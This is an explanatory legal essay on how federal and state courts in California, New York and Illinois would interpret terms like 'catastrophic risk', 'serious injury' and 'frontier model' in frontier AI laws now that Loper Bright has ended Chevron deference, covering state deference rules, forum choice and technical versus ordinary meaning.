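# How US courts would read AI risk terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "frontier model" after the end of Chevron deference

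## The AI laws at issue and the end of Chevron deference

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, which places duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. These duties depend on a few defined terms. California's act, reproduced in AGORA's online archive as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in certain listed ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The act requires large companies that train frontier models, but not companies outside its definitions, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow that plan, and report certain incidents to the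 state.

California's legislators defined "catastrophic risk" but not "material", "foreseeable" or "serious injury", and a company and the state could easily disagree about what any of these terms means. A judge usually decides such disagreements. For forty years, though, federal judges often had to accept a federal agency's interpretation of a federal statute, under a rule called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended that rule in June 2024, in Loper Bright. That decision mostly doesn't govern how courts read the AI risk terms, because it concerns federal statutes and federal agencies, and the terms in force are mostly in state law.

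### Who fixes the meaning of a word

A legislature writes a statute and may define words in it. It may also give an agency the power to fill in details, and a rule the agency makes under that power (a legislative rule) has the force of law. Agencies also publish interpretive rules, which give their views of what a statute means without using any such power and bind nobody outside the agency. When two parties dispute what the law required of one of them, a court often has to settle what the words mean to decide the case. Its judgment binds those parties, and an appellate court's reading also binds the courts below it in later cases. A legislature that dislikes the result can amend the statute.

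James Madison expected new laws to stay "more or less obscure and equivocal" until a series of cases had settled their meaning. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted him in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). California's act has been in force for eleven months, so courts have had little time to settle its meaning.

### Chevron's two steps

Chevron deference takes its name from a case about the meaning of "stationary source". In 1977 Congress told states whose air fell short of national standards to require permits for new or modified major stationary sources of pollution. The dispute was over whether a "source" meant each boiler and smokestack or the whole factory. An older section of the Clean Air Act, written for another program, defined a stationary source as any building, structure, facility or installation that emits a pollutant. That definition does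 little to settle the question, because a factory is a facility and a boiler is arguably an installation.

In 1981, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) answered with a regulation that defined those four words, in turn, as all the polluting activities that belong to one industrial grouping, occupy adjoining land and are under the same person's control. States could then treat a whole factory as though a single bubble enclosed it, and the factory's owner could replace a piece of equipment without meeting the permit conditions so long as total emissions did not rise. The AI laws invite the same kind of dispute, in which the legislature defines a term and people then argue over the words of the definition.

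Environmental groups sued, and a federal appeals court threw the regulation out. It reasoned that Congress meant the permit program to improve the air, and that a bubble suited only programs meant to keep air from getting worse. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984), the justices reversed without dissent, though three of the nine took no part in the decision. Justice John Paul Stevens set out two steps for a court reviewing an agency's reading of a statute that the agency administers:

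1. The court asks whether Congress directly addressed the precise question. If it did, its answer controls, whatever the agency thinks.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous on the point, the court asks only whether the agency's answer is a permissible one. The judge must accept a permissible answer even if he or she would have read the words differently.

The EPA won at the second step. Stevens found no sign that Congress had thought about bubbles, and he found the agency's compromise between cleaner air and economic growth reasonable. The EPA had ruled out the bubble for these same states in 1980 and reversed itself in 1981, after a new administration took office, but Stevens did not hold the reversal against the agency. So an agency could lawfully give the same phrase in a statute two different meanings in successive years, and a court that found both permissible would have had to uphold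 each.

The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) identifies three assumptions behind Chevron deference: that Congress intends agencies to resolve the ambiguities it leaves in statutes, that agencies know more than courts about the statutes they administer, and that agencies have a better claim than judges to make policy because they answer to elected officials. The Supreme Court came to doubt the first assumption in particular. It largely confined Chevron to rules that agencies had made through formal procedures, declined to apply it to questions of great economic and political significance, and after 2016 stopped deferring under it altogether. Lower courts were still bound by Chevron and kept applying it until the Court overruled it.

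### Loper Bright

The case that ended Chevron deference was about who pays for observers on herring boats. Under the federal fisheries statute, the Magnuson-Stevens Act, a fishery's management plan may require boats to carry observers who collect conservation data. The Act requires foreign vessels, boats in certain quota programs, and boats in the North Pacific to pay for observers, and it caps the fees for the last two groups at two or three percent of the value of the catch. It has no comparable provision for Atlantic herring boats.

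In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service, which administers the act, issued a rule that aimed to put observers on half of the trips made by certain herring boats. If the agency wanted an observer on a trip but did not pay for one, the boat had to hire one. The agency estimated that an observer would cost up to $710 a day, which could cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent.

Two groups of fishing companies sued in different courts, and both lost. The appeals court in Washington found the statute "not wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the agency. Judge Walker dissented, arguing that the agency had no power to require industry-paid observers because Congress had provided for them elsewhere but not here. His argument is ordinary statutory interpretation and may well be right, but under Chevron the majority didn't have to decide whether it was better than the agency's. The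 appeals court in Boston reasoned from the premise that regulated businesses normally bear the cost of complying, and upheld the rule without deciding which step of Chevron its ruling rested on.

The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether Chevron should stand. Six justices voted to overrule it and three dissented, one of whom took part in only one of the two cases. The Court then sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding who pays for the observers.

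Roberts rested the decision on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how courts review federal agencies. Under that section the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". In the same section Congress set more deferential standards for reviewing policy and fact. A court sets aside a policy choice if it is arbitrary or capricious, and a finding of fact in a formal proceeding if substantial evidence does not support it. Congress set no deferential standard for questions of law. It also put statutes and the Constitution in the same clause, and Roberts took it as settled that courts owe agencies no deference on the Constitution.

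Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, pointed out that section 706 does not expressly require judges to decide legal questions afresh. She also relied on cases from the 1940s in which the Court had deferred to agencies, including one that accepted the labor board's view that newsboys were "employees". Roberts conceded her point about the text, but thought the tradition of judges deciding such questions for themselves was too plain to need stating. He read the 1940s cases as concerning how a term applied to facts an agency had found, which he considered a separate question from what the term means.

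Kagan and Roberts disagreed about whether interpretation can always settle what a statute means. Kagan thought a judge could use every interpretive tool and still find a gap, which Congress would generally want the agency to fill. Roberts answered that judges in ordinary lawsuits that don't involve an agency must still choose the best reading, and that a statute always has one. "[I]f it is not the best, it is not permissible," he wrote. This seems too strong as a description of language, since two careful judges could easily settle on different best readings of "material risk". But his rule makes it clear enough that the judge chooses the reading.

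Suppose Congress enacted California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the federal agency administering it read "serious injury" to include psychiatric harm. Before June 2024, a court that found the phrase ambiguous would probably have had to accept that reading if it was reasonable. Now the court must decide for itself whether "serious injury" includes psychiatric harm, and if it decides otherwise, the agency loses even if its reading is reasonable.

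The decision has limits even within federal law. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and courts must then respect what the agency does within that power. Earlier holdings that used Chevron to find particular agency actions lawful also stand, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave the holding on the EPA's bubble as an example. A court's reliance on Chevron is not enough reason to overrule such a holding. A lawyer researching a technical term in a federal statute therefore still has to read the cases from 1984 to 2024, mainly for their results.

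### Skidmore weight

Judges who interpret a statute for themselves may still give weight to the agency's view, and a 1944 test that Loper Bright left in place determines how much. The test comes from a case brought by seven employees of a meatpacking plant in Fort Worth, Texas. They had agreed to spend three and a half to four nights a week in or near the company's fire hall in case of an alarm. Alarms were rare, and the men slept, played pool or dominoes and listened to the radio. The company paid them 50 cents (later 64) for each alarm they answered. They sued under the Fair Labor Standards Act for about $77,000 in overtime, damages and legal fees. The trial judge ruled against them, saying that such pleasant pursuits were not work.

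Congress had created the Administrator of the Wage and Hour Division to look into such matters. He could investigate employers and go to court for an injunction against them, but Congress had left it to judges to decide whether a given case fell under the act. He had, however, published a bulletin on waiting time, and in a brief to the Supreme Court he applied it to the firemen, arguing that their sleeping and eating hours should not count as work but the rest of their time on call should.

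In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), Justice Robert Jackson held that the Administrator's opinions did not bind the courts but deserved respect, because they drew on wider experience than a judge was likely to have. An opinion's weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the issue, the validity of its reasoning, its consistency with the agency's earlier and later positions, and whatever else gives it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider without assuming that waiting can never be work.

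Skidmore weight is a matter of degree, whereas Chevron deference was closer to all-or-nothing. The EPA's change of interpretation between 1980 and 1981 made no difference under Chevron, but it would have counted against the agency under Skidmore. Roberts also drew on older cases to stress that an agency's reading is especially useful to a court if the agency issued it at about the time the statute passed and has kept to it since. A reading that first appears in the middle of a lawsuit would presumably carry much less weight.

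The test alone gives little indication of how often agencies will win. The Congressional Research Service thought agencies might win less often in the lower courts without Chevron. It also thought courts could limit that effect by relying more on Skidmore or by finding more readily that Congress had delegated the question to the agency.

### The AI laws and who enforces them

Three states had enacted frontier AI laws by December 2026, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the same three. Only California's is in force. In Congress, terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "frontier model" appear in bills that have not passed.

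| Law | Status in December 2026 | State body that oversees developers' reports | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California) | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Amended March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
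| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Attorney General; the agency itself for missing or false disclosure filings |

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. They apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. Smaller developers of frontier models have some of the same duties, including reporting incidents, but the penalty section does not cover them.

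Some employees, as well as the Attorney General, can bring these terms before a California judge. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and they can sue over retaliation. Such a case may depend on whether the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". A court could well rule on the term in an employment dispute before it does so in any penalty case.

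Illinois's law is the newest and in some respects the most demanding. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York imposes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin on 1 January 2028, as does the duty to publish and follow a safety plan, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. Other duties begin on 1 January 2027, including the duty to report a critical safety incident, one of a short list of serious events, within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and again only the Attorney General can sue for them.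 The act creates no private right to sue over violations, but it amends the state's Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation against employees who report them.

Illinois also gives its emergency management agency a small enforcement power. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the agency, renew it every year and pay a share of the agency's costs. If a filing is missing or false, the agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. The agency will therefore interpret some of the act's terms before a court does. One of those terms is unclear. The penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but the act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably take the phrase to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since those are the companies that have to file,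 but a company facing a daily penalty would have some reason to argue otherwise.

The three laws share much of their wording, and the core of the "catastrophic risk" definition is nearly identical in California and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore describes the laws as a de facto national compliance standard, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them in essence a national framework. That is a fair description for compliance departments, but lawyers can't assume that the shared wording will mean the same thing in every state, because each state's highest court has the final say on its own statutes. Illinois courts need not read "material risk" as California courts do, though they may well find a careful California opinion persuasive.

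### Where Loper Bright stops

Loper Bright does not provide the missing uniformity. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the decision relied exclusively on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to federal agencies. California's Office of Emergency Services and state attorneys general are not federal agencies. The fishing companies also argued that Chevron was unconstitutional, which might have given the ruling a wider reach, but the majority did not address that argument.

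In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that Chevron deference took away part of the judicial power that Article III of the Constitution gives to the courts and let the executive branch exercise power that does not belong to it. Even if a majority had agreed with him, the result for state law would have been much the same, since Article III sets up the federal courts and leaves the states to arrange their own.

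State judges may borrow Roberts's reasoning, but they don't have to. A California court reading SB 53 starts from California's own law on how much to defer to an agency's interpretation, and courts in New York and Illinois start from theirs. Those rules may turn out to be more or less favorable to agencies than Loper Bright.

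## Which court decides, and whose rule on deference it follows

In a dispute over one of these terms, the type of statute (state or federal) and the kind of court hearing the case determine whose rule on deference applies.

| Statute | Court | Whose rule on deference | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | State | The state's own | The state's highest court has the final say on its statutes |
| State | Federal | Normally the state's own, as its highest court applies it or probably would | A federal court can't give a state statute a meaning of its own |
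| Federal | Federal | Loper Bright, with Skidmore weight for the agency's view | Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act |
| Federal | State | Probably Loper Bright, though this is less settled | The U.S. Supreme Court has the final say on federal law, but section 706 concerns review of federal agencies |

Most disputes over the AI laws will probably involve a state statute and be heard in state court. Federal courts can hear state-law disputes between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. A state doesn't count as a citizen for this purpose, so a developer generally can't move an attorney general's penalty suit to federal court on that basis. An employee who sues over retaliation and lives in a different state from the company could well end up in federal court. So could a developer that challenges one of the laws under the U.S. Constitution, and the judge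 would often have to interpret a term before deciding whether it is too vague.

Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a federal judge reading a state statute has had to follow the state's highest court. If that court hasn't ruled on the point, the judge predicts how it would rule, using its decisions on similar questions, the rulings of the state's lower appeals courts, and the state's own methods of interpretation.

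These predictions can be wrong. The insurer GEICO sued an acupuncturist in federal court, partly under a federal racketeering statute, for paying people to send him patients. A New York regulation let insurers refuse to pay a provider who failed to meet a "licensing requirement", and GEICO's claims depended on whether the ban on paying for referrals was one. The trial judge decided in 2022 that it was. GEICO won about $6.6 million, according to Mealey's *New York High Court Answers 'Misconduct' Denial Question In $6.6M No-Fault Dispute* (2025). The federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, could not confidently predict the answer, so it sent the question to New York's highest court, a procedure called certification. That court disagreed with the trial judge in November 2025, and the Second Circuit threw out the judgment in *GEICO v. Mayzenberg* (2026).

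The highest courts of California and New York accept certified questions from federal appeals courts but not from federal trial judges. The first federal judge who has to interpret "catastrophic risk" in either state's law will therefore have to predict how that state's highest court would read it.

If Congress passes one of its AI bills, federal courts will read it under *Loper Bright*. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists several questions the decision left open, including how much weight an agency's view should get and whether "independent judgment" means the same as *de novo* review, in which a court decides the question afresh.

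State courts sometimes have to read federal statutes too. Pacific Legal Foundation's *State Deference Map*, compiled by a group that campaigns against deference, cites a 2022 Connecticut decision for the rule that courts defer fully to an agency's reading of a federal statute if that reading fills a gap. That rule looks a lot like Chevron. I would be surprised if it survived for federal agencies, because the same federal words could then mean one thing in a Connecticut court and another in a federal court in the same state.

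### California

California's leading case on deference is a tax dispute over musical instruments that the Yamaha Corporation gave away. The company had bought instruments outside California without paying tax, stored them in a California warehouse, and given some to artists, dealers and media representatives. The state's tax board charged use tax on the gifts. Yamaha paid about $700,000 under protest and sued, arguing that it owed nothing on gifts to people in other states. The board relied on an annotation, a one- or two-sentence summary of its attorneys' view that a gift is taxable if the donor gives up control of it in California. The Court of Appeal treated the annotation as settling the case.

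The California Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brown (1998), in *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Bd. of Equalization*, distinguished two kinds of agency rule by the source of their authority:

- **Quasi-legislative rules** are California's name for legislative rules. A valid one binds courts as firmly as a statute does. A judge checks only that the rule falls within the delegated power and is reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. The agency gets no deference on how far its delegated power extends.
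- **Interpretive rules** give the agency's legal opinion. Judges must read the statute for themselves and treat the agency's view as "one among several tools".

The weight a court gives an interpretive rule depends on two groups of factors, which Brown took from the law professor Michael Asimow. The first group concerns whether the agency is better placed than a court to read the text, as it may be if the text is technical, obscure or bound up with questions of fact and policy. The second concerns whether the agency is probably right. Careful, consistent and early readings get more weight, much as they do in federal court under Skidmore, on which Brown also drew. Readings also get more weight if senior officials were involved or if the public had a chance to comment.

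A court would probably give weight to guidance on a technical phrase in SB 53 if California's Office of Emergency Services published it after public comment and soon after the act took effect. An email from one staff member would carry little weight. The Attorney General's reading in a penalty suit might not carry much more, because the court in Brown relied on an earlier case in which the tax board's argument was dismissed as "merely its litigating position".

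An agency's expertise alone doesn't guarantee deference. Thomson Reuters' *The Shifting Deference Landscape* describes a California tax dispute with Microsoft. The state's Office of Tax Appeals accepted that the tax agency's technical expertise favored deference, but still rejected the agency's reading as inconsistent with well-established law.

Until 2025, California courts deferred much more to the state's Public Utilities Commission than to other state agencies. Under *Greyhound*, a 1968 decision, courts upheld the commission's reading of its own code unless that reading bore no reasonable relation to the statute's purposes and language. In 2022 the commission cut what utilities pay customers for power from rooftop solar panels. Environmental groups argued that the new rates violated a 2013 statute, but the Court of Appeal upheld the rates under *Greyhound*.

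The California Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. In *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com.* (2025), Justice Kruger pointed out that the legislature had rewritten the judicial review provisions in the 1990s. It had also said in 1998 that it wanted courts to review most of the commission's decisions as they review those of other state agencies, which meant applying *Yamaha*. The Attorney General, whose office enforces SB 53, had argued for keeping *Greyhound*, partly because the state constitution establishes the commission and gives it some judicial functions. Kruger answered that the same constitution lets the legislature decide how courts review the commission.

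Kruger based this holding on California statutes and on Yamaha, which was decided 26 years before Loper Bright. California had independently reached much the same position as the federal courts.

### New York

New York courts give an agency's reading of a statute more deference the more it draws on special competence the agency has built up in administering that statute. They need not defer at all if the question is one of "pure statutory reading and analysis". Lawyers trace this rule to *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980), and *Chevron Doctrine Overruled* (McCoy, 2024) quotes two later decisions that restate it.

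McCoy gives an example from February 2024. New York taxed qualifying manufacturers' income at zero percent, and the winemaker E. & J. Gallo claimed that rate for a vineyard that a contractor ran on its behalf. The tax department had stated in a published memorandum that contracted-out production didn't count. An administrative law judge gave the memorandum no deference, read the words "used by" in their ordinary sense, and ruled for Gallo.

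New York agencies get much more deference when they interpret their own regulations. In the acupuncturist's case, *Government Employees Ins. Co. v Mayzenberg*, Judge Rivera (2025) wrote for six of the seven judges that courts must defer to an agency's rational reading of its own regulation in its area of expertise. The Department of Financial Services had told the court that "licensing requirement" meant a condition for getting a license, and did not cover later misconduct unless state regulators had acted on it. Rivera found that reading rational, reasoning that a provider who breaks the referral rules may keep the license, so following those rules can't be a "necessary" requirement for practicing.

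Chief Judge Wilson dissented. He thought the department had contradicted its briefs in earlier cases and had first taken a position on this exact issue in July 2025, in a brief for this case. He cited *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which the U.S. Supreme Court told federal courts not to defer to a "convenient litigating position", but he conceded that New York had not yet developed an equivalent doctrine. *No-Fault Regulations* (Polster and Mann, 2025) compares the ruling with *Loper Bright* and concludes that New York courts must still defer to state agencies on their own regulations. An appellate court restated the rule in *Matter of Tomei v. McDonald*, with an exception for interpretations that contradict a regulation's plain meaning.

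This matters for the RAISE Act because the office that oversees developers' reports sits inside the same Department of Financial Services. A court may give no weight to the office's view if it only gives its opinion of what a word in the act means, but once the office has validly defined the word in a regulation, a court would probably accept any rational explanation it later gives of that definition.

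### Illinois

Illinois gives agencies the most deference of the three states. In a 2017 tax case involving Citibank, which Pacific Legal Foundation quotes, the Illinois Supreme Court said that an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute can create a presumption of correctness "only slightly less persuasive than a judicial construction". The agency must have adopted the reading at about the time of the statute and kept to it consistently for a long time, and the legislature must have acquiesced. In 2020, a state appeals court went further and held that a reading that fits the overall statutory scheme can deserve deference even if the statute isn't ambiguous.

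No agency can have a long-standing reading of an act signed in July 2026, so the Illinois Emergency Management Agency would have to rely for the first few years on the general rule that agency readings deserve "substantial weight and deference". An agency in California could not count on that much deference.

Loper Bright doesn't appear to have changed the Illinois rule so far. K&L Gates' *A Year After Loper Bright Part II* (2025) puts Illinois among the states whose courts defer to agencies at least as strongly as Chevron required. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1048* (2025) would end that deference. A single Republican member introduced the bill, and it went to the House Rules Committee the same day.

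### The states that have ended deference

None of the three states with frontier AI laws has abolished deference, but many others have, and any of them could pass a similar law. Pacific Legal Foundation counts one state that has limited deference by ballot measure, nine by court decision and sixteen by statute. Those totals include states that have only narrowed it. The clearest cases include:

| How the state ended deference | States |
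|---|---|
| Constitutional amendment | Florida (2018) |
| Statute | Arizona (2018), Idaho and Indiana (2024), Kentucky and Louisiana (2025), Alabama, Georgia and Kansas (2026) |
| Court decision | Delaware (1999), Kansas (2013), Mississippi (2018), Arkansas (2020, for statutes) |
| Court decision, then statute | Wisconsin (2018 decision) |

K&L Gates adds North Carolina, Missouri, Oklahoma, Texas and Utah, which it says ended or significantly limited deference in 2025. But Hawaii's supreme court rejected Loper Bright's reasoning in 2024 and said it would keep deferring to agencies with knowledge of complex subjects.

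An agency's view can still matter after deference ends. Wisconsin's statute forbids deference but requires courts to give "due weight" to the agency's views, as Marquette University Law School's *The Changing Federal and Wisconsin Law of Judicial Deference to Administrative Agencies* (2025) explains. In its first decision under the new law in Arizona, the state supreme court presumed that legislators had adopted an agency's existing definition when they used the same term. Three dissenting justices complained that this brought deference back.

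The Illinois bill would go further than Loper Bright by requiring judges to resolve any remaining doubt in favor of a reasonable reading that limits agency power and maximizes individual liberty. Under such a rule, a developer could win a case over "material risk" even if the judge thought the agency's reading was equally good.

### One phrase in four courts

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count people who suffer "serious injury". Suppose a developer finds that its model could leave many people with lasting psychiatric illness but no physical wounds, and decides this isn't a catastrophic risk. Suppose also that the responsible office in each state has posted a web page saying such illness counts.

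In a California state court, where the Attorney General is seeking a penalty, the judge interprets "serious injury" independently and then decides how much weight to give the web page under Yamaha. The page dates from about the same time as the act, and an emergency office has some expertise in casualties. But the phrase isn't very technical, and nobody outside the office had a chance to comment, so I expect the page to help the state only a little.

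A federal court in California might have to interpret the same phrase in an employee's retaliation suit. It would also apply Yamaha, but to predict how the California Supreme Court would rule, and its interpretation wouldn't bind California courts.

A New York state court would probably call this a question of pure statutory reading and give the web page no weight. New York's no-fault insurance law limits many lawsuits over car accidents to cases of "serious injury", and the state's judges have interpreted that phrase for decades. One side would surely cite those cases, although a threshold for car accident claims is a doubtful guide to a law about mass casualties. A federal court in New York would consider the same material, and the federal appeals court could certify the question, as it did in the acupuncturist's case.

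The two states could therefore give "serious injury" different meanings for reasons that have little to do with their rules on deference. Deference would matter more if New York's office had defined the phrase in a valid regulation, or if the case arose in Illinois after the agency there had interpreted the phrase the same way for ten years.

### Whether the forum changes the outcome

The acupuncturist's case is good evidence that the choice of court can change the outcome. A federal trial judge and New York's highest court read the same two words in opposite ways, and a $6.6 million judgment depended on the difference. An agency also filed a brief supporting the winning side, in which, according to the dissent, it took a new position for that case. A federal court applying *Kisor* to a federal agency might well have given such a brief no deference.

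Yet Rivera also wrote that the department's reading fully matched the ordinary rules of construction. If so, her court might have reached the same answer without deference, and the trial judge read the regulation differently.

The California solar case points the other way. When it returned to the Court of Appeal, the judges had to drop *Greyhound* and interpret the 2013 statute independently, but they upheld the rates again in *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2026). The ruling is limited evidence because the same court was reconsidering its own earlier conclusion. The court also classed the commission's decision as quasi-legislative, since the legislature had told the commission to design the rates and the commission had held 12 days of hearings and reviewed 19 proposals. The commission therefore kept a good deal of discretion even under the stricter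 standard. In the Environmental Working Group's *Petition for Review* (2026), the challengers asked the California Supreme Court to take the case again.

When an agency informally interprets an ordinary word, the choice between California's rule and New York's will probably change the outcome of few cases. Whether the agency acted under delegated power is likely to matter more. In California, a judge must follow a valid quasi-legislative rule but can treat the same words on an agency web page only as persuasive.

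## Reading a technical term: frontier model

For the first few years, judges will often have to interpret a disputed word in one of the AI laws before any agency has validly defined it. They usually start with the legislature's definition. They then ask what the undefined words in that definition meant when the legislature passed the law, and whether to read them as the public or the trade would. If two readings are still possible, they use the rest of the act, its purpose and its drafting history to help choose between them. Expert witnesses mostly explain facts, such as how engineers count computing operations. Judges disagree about how much the later steps should matter, and many stop as soon as the words seem clear.

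### The definition and the words inside it

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset. In reinforcement learning, the developer's software scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model toward higher scores.

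Engineers use "frontier model" loosely to mean the most capable current models. Once a legislature defines the term, that usage hardly matters. Crowell & Moring reported in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be much less capable than the best models, but California will still treat them as frontier models unless its legislature changes the threshold.

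A company with an outdated model might object that the legislators never meant to regulate it, since they wrote in the act's findings that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This argument is weak because a stated purpose can help a judge choose between two meanings but can't change the 10^26 threshold. The legislators also expected the number to go out of date, and they required California's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition to fit models at the frontier. A judge who adjusted the number would be doing the legislature's job. For the same reason, the state can't apply the definition to a model that matches the best ones but took only 8 × 10^25 operations to train.

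A model above the compute threshold is a frontier model only if it is also a foundation model, which means it must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A general chatbot plainly meets all three conditions. But suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model only on DNA and protein sequences. Biologists could adapt it to many tasks, but it produces only biological sequences, and it's debatable whether a billion genomes are a "broad" data set. The developer would probably win by arguing that the model isn't designed for generality of output, since failing one condition is enough to exclude it.

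### Everyday meaning and trade meaning

Stanford researchers coined "foundation model" in 2021 for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and California's definition follows theirs closely. Lawyers for the company with the DNA model would therefore want to know whether a judge would read "broad" as AI researchers do.

The classic case for everyday meaning is *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), about whether tomatoes were subject to a 10 percent duty on imported vegetables. Fruit was duty-free, so the importers argued that a tomato is botanically a fruit. Two witnesses from the produce trade testified that "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special meaning in commerce. The Supreme Court then used the ordinary meaning and held that tomatoes are vegetables, because people think of them that way and eat them with dinner, not for dessert.

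In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the Court chose a phrase's technical meaning over its everyday one. Corning paid the men who inspected its glassware at night more than the women who did the same work by day. The Equal Pay Act requires equal pay for equal work under similar "working conditions", and Corning argued that working at night was a different condition, as it surely is in everyday speech. The Court ruled against Corning because specialists in job evaluation used the phrase only for surroundings, such as fumes, and for physical hazards. Industry witnesses had explained their system to Congress while it was considering the bill, and Corning's own job-grading system used the phrase in that sense.

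The two cases differ mostly in their evidence. Corning's opponents could show a settled technical usage that Congress knew about, while the tomato importers could show only that botanists use the word differently from cooks. Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner advise in a treatise, quoted in *What Is Original Public Meaning* (2024), that if a text addresses a technical subject, "a specialized meaning is to be expected". SB 53 addresses a technical subject and regulates companies that employ many engineers, so a court would probably give "fine-tuning" and "floating-point" their engineering sense. "Material", in "other material modifications", is a legal term rather than an engineering one.

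Many judges who prefer ordinary meaning justify it by saying that a law should mean what it communicates to the public. In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) tested what the public takes from legal texts, in five studies with 4,365 participants. They found that people pay attention to the kind of text they are reading and regularly give phrases in a law a technical legal meaning. In the first study, participants credited legal experts with special knowledge of what legal words mean and deferred to their interpretations. These findings weaken the main argument for presuming everyday meaning. They are only indirect evidence of how people would read "fine-tuning", though, because the main finding concerns legal terms, and readers might not defer to engineers in the same way.

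### Unfinished guns and half-trained models

The Supreme Court's most useful recent example of reading a technical noun is *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a case about guns that buyers finish at home. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines "firearm" to include any weapon that fires a projectile with an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also covers the weapon's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. In 2022 the federal firearms bureau applied the definition to kits of parts and to unfinished frames. Gun makers and hobbyists sued, arguing that no kit could ever qualify. Seven of the nine justices rejected that argument.

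Justice Neil Gorsuch focused on one kit, "Buy Build Shoot", which someone who had never seen it before made into a pistol in 21 minutes. Dictionaries from the 1960s defined a weapon as an instrument of combat. Gorsuch observed that people often use the name of a manufactured thing for an unfinished one, as when someone calls a box of IKEA parts a table. That showed only that "weapon" could include an unfinished gun. To show that Congress had used the word that way, he pointed out that the statute's definition expressly includes starter guns, which fire blanks until someone spends up to an hour converting them, and the kit needed no more work than that.

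Gorsuch accepted that this reasoning has limits, since few people would call a pile of logs a table. The challengers had attacked the whole rule, so the Court needed to find only one kit that qualified. It left less complete kits for later cases.

Justice Clarence Thomas's best argument about frames, in dissent, was that Congress wrote "readily be converted" into the clause on weapons and left it out of the clause on frames. He applied a canon, or rule of thumb about language, under which judges presume that such an omission is deliberate. Gorsuch relied on another canon, that a word keeps its meaning throughout a statute. Elsewhere the act requires a serial number on the frame of every firearm, including some firearms whose frames are unfinished. Both canons are well established, but here they supported opposite readings. In *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and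 Nourse (2022) proposed testing which canons ordinary readers follow, and tried this with 4,500 people and a sample of law students.

When Congress passed the act in 1968, the equipment for making a reliable gun at home cost far too much for most people. The Court kept the 1968 meaning of "weapon" and applied it to a new product. A California court could likewise keep the September 2025 meaning of "training" and apply it to a method invented later.

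The unfinished gun also has a close counterpart in AI. Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and has completed 4 × 10^25. The company is probably already a frontier developer under California law, even though the words "was trained" suggest that no frontier model exists yet. California's legislators defined a "frontier developer" to include someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. That wording makes sense only if an unfinished model can be a frontier model, much as the mention of starter guns made sense only if an unfinished weapon could be a weapon.

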